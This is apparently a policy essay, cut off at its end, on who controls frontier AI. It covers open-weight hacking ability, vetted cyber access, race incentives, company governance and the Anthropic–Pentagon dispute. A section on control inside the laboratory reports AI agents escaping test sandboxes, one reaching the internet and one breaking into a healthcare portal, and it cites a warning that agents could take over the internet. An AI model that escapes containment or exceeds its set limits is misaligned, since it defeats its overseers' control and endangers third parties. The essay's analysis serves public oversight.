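The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that removing hacking knowledge lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The effect was probably small because Moonshot wanted to keep the model's coding ability, and a model that is good at understanding and writing code is also good at finding mistakes in it. Anyone who downloads the weights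 can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a modest aim, because the frontier includes models such as Mythos that most people cannot use, and a published model can be far weaker and still be the best hacking tool available to a criminal. British and American government testers found that the earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 helped with attacks without resistance.

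The American government has also accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling an Anthropic model, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If the accusation is true, some of the abilities that Anthropic sells under restrictions have reached the public without those restrictions.

### Control inside the laboratory

A developer that keeps a model in-house has no customers who could misuse it, but it still has to control the model. In 2026, several developers' systems escaped the environments meant to contain them. Besides the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the internet from a secure test environment in Britain, although OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports no direct harm. An OpenAI system broke into Australia's healthcare portal, according to Homeland Security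 News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*.

These failures undermine any claim that developers have positive control over their agents. The developers and testers had the authority to decide where the agents could act, but on these occasions the agents went beyond those limits without help from a thief or hostile customer. A warhead stays where soldiers put it, so its guards can concentrate on people, whereas an AI agent may itself find a way past a barrier while working on a task. War on the Rocks concludes that surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for AI. It recommends stricter security for test environments and adds that protecting the public may also require delaying the release of more capable models.

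Homeland Security News Wire points out that government control did not prevent nuclear accidents. It cites the "demon core", a plutonium sphere that gave two scientists fatal doses of radiation in separate accidents at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. Its handlers worked for the government and knew the danger. However, the effects of those accidents were confined to one room, while an AI agent with internet access can reach computers on another continent.

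### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose someone notices a possible flaw in the software that stores a hospital's patient records. They send part of the code to a model, ask whether the flaw is serious, and request a program that demonstrates it. A defender could use the program to persuade the software's overworked maintainers that the flaw is real, and the maintainers could run it again after the repair to check that the flaw is gone. An attacker could use the same program to break in. The defender and the attacker may send the same request, word for word, and the best answer to both may be the same.

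A filter that checks only the request has to treat both senders alike. Fable would probably pass the request to the weaker model either way, which protects the hospital from the attacker but gives the defender a poorer answer. Removing hacking material from the training data has the same effect. The scanning service would give the defender a suggested repair and no attack program. But an attacker can learn where to look from a description of a flaw, so the provider must ensure that customers scan only their own code. This is difficult with open-source software, because anyone can copy it.

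Vetting can treat the two senders differently because it looks at who they are. Under the rules that Anthropic introduced in October, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the defender has three levels of access to choose from:

- **Defense Access** covers checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
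- **Red Team Access** covers writing exploits and authorised test attacks. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each. They must confirm that they carry out background checks, and in-house teams must also confirm that the owner of a system has approved each test.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users, and the US government helps to review every application.

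An independent researcher could therefore get help confirming the flaw but might not get the demonstration. An attacker would have to lie convincingly, steal an approved user's account or already work for an approved organisation. A passport proves a person's identity but is little evidence of their intentions, so Anthropic also requires most users to let it keep records of what they do.

An attacker refused by Fable could also put the question to an open-weight model. As long as the restricted models are much better, having to switch hinders the attacker considerably. As open models catch up, the restriction hinders attackers less, but it still burdens honest users who lack approval.

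### Who chooses the trusted users

The developer decides who can use most restricted models. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In April, about 40 organisations were getting Mythos, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own programme if they passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Admitting more users helps more defenders but gives more people a chance to leak or misuse the model.

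Anthropic's first choices for access were reasonable if the aim was to protect as many people as possible, since a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software can affect a large part of the world. But the choices favoured organisations that were already powerful. A security company without access may be unable to match the products of a rival that has it. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, because they may not keep up with the attackers. The October rules opened the lowest level to independent researchers and volunteers, though a new testing firm may still struggle to qualify for the middle level. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

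Foreign defenders also depend on American decisions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the shutdown after the June order on foreign users frustrated the security teams that had been using Anthropic's newest models. Not all of Anthropic's trusted partners are purely defensive, either. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. A bank in a country that the agency spies on might disagree with Anthropic about which partners to trust.

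In 1946, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to guard against monopoly when it issued licences. Anthropic's rules impose no comparable duty on the company and let it limit or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. In April, the company suggested that an independent body with members from both business and government might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

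## The case for commercial development

Anthropic's access rules leave a private company in charge of a dangerous product, and many people think a company should be in charge. They argue that most of AI's value lies in wide civilian use, and that private investors fund its development on a scale governments have not matched. They also argue that competition keeps any one body from holding all the power, that wide use exposes faults early and gives defenders time to prepare, and that a country that restrains its own firms lets other countries take the lead.

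### What people gain from wide use

Some of the best evidence that AI is beneficial comes from breast-cancer screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent rarer in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference.

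However, the result provides little evidence about frontier models. The screening system reads X-ray images and cannot write software or plan an attack, so a government could strictly control frontier models without restricting that system.

The best sign that general-purpose models are valuable is that customers keep paying for them. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. It found that 73 per cent expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut, although many expected to wait years for a return. National growth figures are weaker evidence, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later benefits from it. The American economy grew at a rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and an economist quoted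 in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) attributed some of this growth to the AI boom.

AI's civilian value is a good reason to let many people use it, but a weaker reason for private ownership, since a public owner could also sell access to everyone.

### Who pays for development

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts that at roughly $36 billion in today's money. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's count in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

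| | Manhattan Project | Five companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, in today's dollars | about $36 billion over five years | up to $828 billion in one year |
| Average per year | about $7 billion | up to $828 billion |
| Share of US output | 0.4% in the peak year | about 2.7% |

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 0.4 per cent of American output, the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, would now be about $122 billion. Total output is therefore about $30.5 trillion, and the $828 billion the companies are spending per year is 2.7 per cent of that, nearly seven times the project's peak share. In dollars, the companies are spending more than a hundred times as much per year as the project did on average, but the share is the fairer measure of effort because the American economy was far smaller in the 1940s.

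The $828 billion is the top of the companies' forecasts, and it includes spending with little connection to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even if only half of it went to AI, the share would be more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak. The project also spent heavily on industrial plant, as AI companies do on data centres. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, more than four-fifths of its money went to the Oak Ridge and Hanford sites, where the fissile material was made, and about 4 per cent to the Los Alamos laboratory.

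Private investment in AI far exceeds anything the United States government spent on the bomb. The government might be able to pay for AI development itself. It spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, and Epoch AI estimates that NASA's share of output at the height of the Moon programme would now be worth $244 billion a year. But Congress would have to approve spending almost as large as the defence budget to replace what investors now provide voluntarily.

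Companies may also be better at deciding what to build. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bomb and the Moon landing each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. The federal energy programmes of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and needed products that would sell, and people generally regard them as less successful. AI has millions of customers who want different things, so it looks more like energy in this respect. A state project to build one military system would not have to meet such varied demands.

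#### What the market fall showed

Investors can also withdraw their money. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In the previous quarter, four of the five big AI spenders had invested more cash than their operations generated. PYMNTS reports that by November, 52 per cent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months.

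The pace of AI development depends partly on how investors feel about future profits, which is unrelated to whether the models are safe. Public funding is not much steadier. It rose and then fell quickly for the bomb, the Moon landing and the energy programmes.

Reliance on investors also makes restraint harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Politicians know that a rule that slowed the industry would reduce many people's savings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called this "the trap" in January, meaning that AI offers so much money that societies struggle to restrain it at all.

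### Competition and the spread of power

After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Competition protected the government from one company's veto, and it protects ordinary customers in the same way. Under a state monopoly, people who disliked the state's rules could not switch to another provider.

The spending that impresses defenders of the market also keeps most competitors out. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. Open-weight models limit the two companies' power somewhat, since a customer can switch to a free model that is a few months behind.

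Competition also spreads power only while the competitors have similar capabilities. If AI systems start to do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow into a large one, leaving a single owner with the kind of power that competition was supposed to prevent. Nobody knows whether this will happen. Defenders of commercial development who rely on competition need a way to preserve it, usually antitrust law.

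### Finding faults through use

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite automatic bug-finding tools as an example of how wide access can help defenders. For years, these tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, including criminals, but defenders have gained more from them because they know their own systems and have full access to the code.

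Frontier models only partly fit this pattern. A fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas an AI agent may also use them to break into a hospital's systems. Defenders also need time to fix flaws, and selling Mythos without restrictions would have removed their head start. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three escapes also happened in tests, without any customers. Wide use will reveal many mistakes that testers miss, but a developer cannot rely on it to find the ones that matter before release.

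### The lead over other countries

President Trump has expressed the fear of losing the lead in AI by saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), two fellows at an American security think tank argue that AI needs clear federal rules that encourage commercial development. They note that Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 so that companies could enter the nuclear business, and they credit the new framework with keeping the United States ahead in both civilian and military nuclear technology.

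The example of the nuclear companies of 1954 supports developing AI commercially under a strong regulator, but it is a poor argument for leaving AI companies alone. Those companies worked under the Atomic Energy Commission's control, and none of them could sell nuclear weapons.

If American companies stopped for a year and nobody else did, they would probably lose their lead, because Chinese developers are only months behind. But commercial development also helps rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on the answers of any hosted model, which is called distillation. A government could slow its companies and still protect its lead by guarding weights, restricting chip exports and acting against distillation. Amodei wants it to do both. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that the two aims are in tension, and that a country in second place will stop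 racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the best-known alternative to the nuclear comparison, which they call "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because businesses must build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. They acknowledge that misuse is a danger and that an attacker need not wait for these steps. To counter misuse, they propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from an attack, whatever its source.

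Resilience to cyberattacks would include paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their defences. Resilience to biological attacks would include checking synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would work against attackers who use a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI at all.

Supporters of commercial development object to nuclear-style control of AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked to some extent because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and they see no such physical bottleneck for AI. If rivals can match a frontier model within months, a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A single discovery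 that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences.

Some advocates of commercial development support audits and transparency, and regard tests before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders more time. They also concede that the American government has been poor at the patient work that resilience requires.

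The essay's warning about escalation is strong, and the June order that led Anthropic to shut down two models gives it some support. Its argument about bottlenecks is less convincing, because training a new frontier model still takes scarce chips. The essay addresses people who misuse AI but offers little on systems that escape their developers.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but not of the risks. AI models acquire abilities that even their developers do not foresee, and he thinks this could justify a government keeping some products off the market. Both sides could be right, because AI could change office work slowly and still cause a sudden catastrophe.

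### What companies do not pay for

A company that sells a dangerous model earns the profit, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill are outside the company. The company can lose no more than it owns. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and it gives each company a reason to take more risk than the public would accept. Competition strengthens that incentive.

Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can take care or rush. A company that rushes always beats one that takes care, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A winner that rushed has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that also destroys the market. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases the 15 per cent figure on surveys of experts. The other numbers are invented. The table gives each company's average earnings.

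| | Company B takes care | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A takes care** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 85 |
| **Company A rushes** | A 85, B 0 | A 42.5, B 42.5 |

A earns more by rushing whether B takes care (85 against 50) or rushes (42.5 against 0). The same is true for B, so both rush and end up with less than if both had taken care, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out deaths in a catastrophe, so it would be the same whether a thousand people died or a billion.

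Executives would presumably care about a catastrophe that might kill them too. If each company counted it as a loss of more than about 233, neither would be the first to rush. But a company that expected its rival to rush would rush too, because its own caution would no longer prevent the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues, who model states rather than companies, call a similar situation "Trust" because both sides would rather stop together but each fears that the other will not. In their fuller model, players who fear the catastrophe enough will pause even if a rival keeps racing.

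Real companies are not always so evenly matched. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 50% farther. The winner received a prize but could lose everything, and the risk depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe step. Falling behind drove players to take risks. In the game, unsafe steps endangered only the player who took them. A company whose mistakes would mainly hurt other people has even less reason to hold back.

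Markets also correct mistakes by trial and error, which works only when someone can undo the mistakes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, a virus or a stolen copy of the weights the way a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that a ban on open weights only delays the spread by months. That is a fair point about any one country's ban, but a few months may be enough to repair software, and releasing a model too early removes that time.

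### The calls for a slowdown

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development (Fortune, 2026). They cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

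On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own, but Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each developer, with the same access as employees.
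2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Governments would seek some coordination with China.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind supported the essay the same day, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he reached this forecast. It also suggests that he may want to raise his rivals' costs, since a rule that Anthropic already follows would burden only the others. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only large companies can afford heavy regulation, which shuts out new ones. Both articles are right about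 Anthropic's interests. But a company in the prisoner's dilemma would also ask for a rule that bound its rivals, so the request is consistent with either an honest or a selfish motive.

Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. They argued that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they objected only to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Altman said the work did not need to wait for one.

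The plaintiffs may find an agreement hard to prove, because public support for an essay is very different from a secret pact. Their legal theory still matters because it would prevent the two companies in the table from agreeing to take care. It would still allow a law that binds everyone, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

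The government preferred to leave AI governance to the companies. In September their chief executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord deals largely with voluntary measures such as safety audits.

The race does not rule out all caution, since some developers have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (quoted in Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). But these were short delays by two leading companies, and a company that is behind has less time to spare.

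### Liability, insurance and reputation

Defenders of commercial development reply that courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and that full damages give developers a financial reason to take care. This works for harms that a company can afford to compensate, such as a break-in at a customer's business, provided the victim can prove which model caused the harm.

The threat of damages works badly for catastrophes. In the example above, damages would have to exceed about 567, nearly six times the value of the whole market, to make a company take care even when its rival rushed. No company could pay that, especially after a catastrophe had destroyed its business, and the threat of damages beyond what a company owns deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

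Insurance could help cover losses that are too large for one company. An insurer would want to inspect developers before covering them, and could charge careless developers more. But insurers estimate risks from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. They would also limit their payouts. Nuclear power companies have insurance, but Congress still capped their liability for accidents.

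Damage to a developer's reputation comes faster than a court ruling. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and customers may well avoid a developer whose agents attack third parties. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry its chips, said that firms must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them. However, customers can punish only the failures they hear about, and they judge a product mainly by what it does for them. A bank that is satisfied with a model, for example, has little reason to ask how securely the developer tests the next one.

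## Who holds authority when companies build advanced AI

The people who control an AI company make its decisions, under pressure from the investors, suppliers and large customers it depends on. Customers, insurers and courts mostly react afterward. The government can sometimes overrule the company, if it has a legal power that applies. American officials tried to do this three times in 2026, against two companies, with different results.

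### Inside the company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive who runs the business. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic changed this arrangement to keep investors from putting profit ahead of safety.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff then campaigned for his return, and that he had his job back five days later. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff and its main investor. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new structure in which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation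 appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation could face the same difficulty if it opposed a chief executive whom investors and employees supported.

Anthropic published its own arrangements in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of share:

| Share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
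| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class A | Public investors, among others | The remaining 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | No general vote |

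Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so Amodei needs the support of three others, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose recent stock-market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. They cannot dismiss Amodei, but they could elect directors who would. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a stronger check on one wayward founder than on all seven acting together. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

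Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House. But the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominations and governance committee.

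Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This protects directors who delay a profitable model because they think it unsafe, but it gives the public no way to insist on a delay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and might fail to identify abilities it ought to restrict.

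### Investors, suppliers and customers

Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, but their shares carry no general voting rights. They have more influence as suppliers, because Anthropic depends on their computers and chips. They also sell their own AI models, and Anthropic warns investors that they might favour those models when setting prices or allocating computing capacity.

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. Six months of those payments would total $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's entire revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter alone was slightly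 more than $16.3 billion, but it depends on how much customers use Anthropic's models, while many of the company's costs are fixed. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling. It could still afford to withdraw a model for some months, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

A single customer has less influence over an AI company. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is well under 1 per cent of the company's revenue. The Pentagon could not have forced Anthropic to change its terms just by ending the contract, and during their dispute officials threatened to make other customers leave too.

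### What the government can do

The government used or threatened four kinds of power in 2026, none of which Congress designed for frontier models. The mildest was its power as a customer. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A national security directive of 5 June requires agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict how officials may use their products, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

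A procurement ban goes further because it also affects what the government's contractors may buy. Two laws let the defence secretary exclude a company from sensitive computer systems as a "supply chain risk".

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president order companies to prioritise work for national defence. In February, Hegseth threatened to use this law to make Anthropic supply its model Claude without restrictions, but he chose a ban instead.

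Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on one company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.

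Officials used these four powers to decide who could buy or use a model. None of them gives officials general authority to approve or forbid training a model, so they largely do not apply to a company that develops one for its own use.

### The chief executive and the president

A former colleague reportedly said that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". War on the Rocks repeats the remark when comparing a chief executive's power over AI releases with a president's power over nuclear launches. The comparison is useful, but chief executives and presidents make these decisions under very different conditions.

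A president facing a nuclear attack has only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles that nobody can recall, while a chief executive can take months to decide whether to release a model. If the model stays on the company's computers, the company can also withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A release becomes irreversible, like a missile launch, only if the company publishes the model's weights.

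Public checks on the president are stronger on paper. They include elections, impeachment and the 25th Amendment, which provides for removing a president who cannot do the job. But all of these are too slow to stop a nuclear launch. The only usual safeguard that could work in time is an officer's refusal to carry out an illegal order.

A company's board, by contrast, can dismiss a chief executive overnight, well before a planned release. But its directors answer to founders, trustees or shareholders, not to the people a dangerous model might harm. According to War on the Rocks, companies face few consequences for straying from their public-spirited mission statements. Employees can resign or protest. Altman's return in 2023 showed how much power they have, but they used it then to defend the chief executive.

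Authority over AI is also divided among more people. The president can keep any American nuclear weapon from being used, but if Amodei decides against releasing a model, Altman or Musk may still release a similar one. A better board at one company would therefore leave much of the danger in place, and Amodei himself has asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

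American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon later gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

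Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a use could be lawful and still wrong. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon saw the restrictions as a private veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. If they did, it is easy to see why a military commander would object. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* states the principle behind the objection, that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to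 fight a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and told him to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei refused. Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

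#### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

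Lin relied partly on how the Pentagon runs Claude. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. After that, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model, change it or switch it off. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the ban and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a manipulation of its design, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes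 the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that the law required deception or an intent to subvert. Otherwise, she warned, the government could treat any contractor as a security risk for enforcing a lawful but unwelcome contract term.

The two rulings interpret differently worded laws, so their legal readings are compatible, but they conflict on why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation, while the Washington judges saw a contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public campaigning on AI safety. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, which does not fit well with a real fear of sabotage. But punishing Anthropic for refusing the contract terms would also explain his actions, and that refusal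 is hard to separate from its public criticism.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review warns that, under the majority's reading, an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might also count as a supply chain risk.

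Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a filing, objecting that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

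Neither side could impose its terms on the other, although the Pentagon might have been able to make Anthropic sell Claude without the two limits by using the Defense Production Act. The state also has not broken the company, which Thompson predicted it would do if AI became powerful enough. The Washington judges noted that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban.

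The case also showed a difference from nuclear command. The locks on American nuclear weapons enforce the government's own decisions about who may use them. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks builds some of its own decisions into the product, and those refusals remain when a customer runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic had already influenced how a Claude model would behave before the Pentagon had it, although Lin was right that the company could not interfere with the model after that.

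### The letter of 12 June

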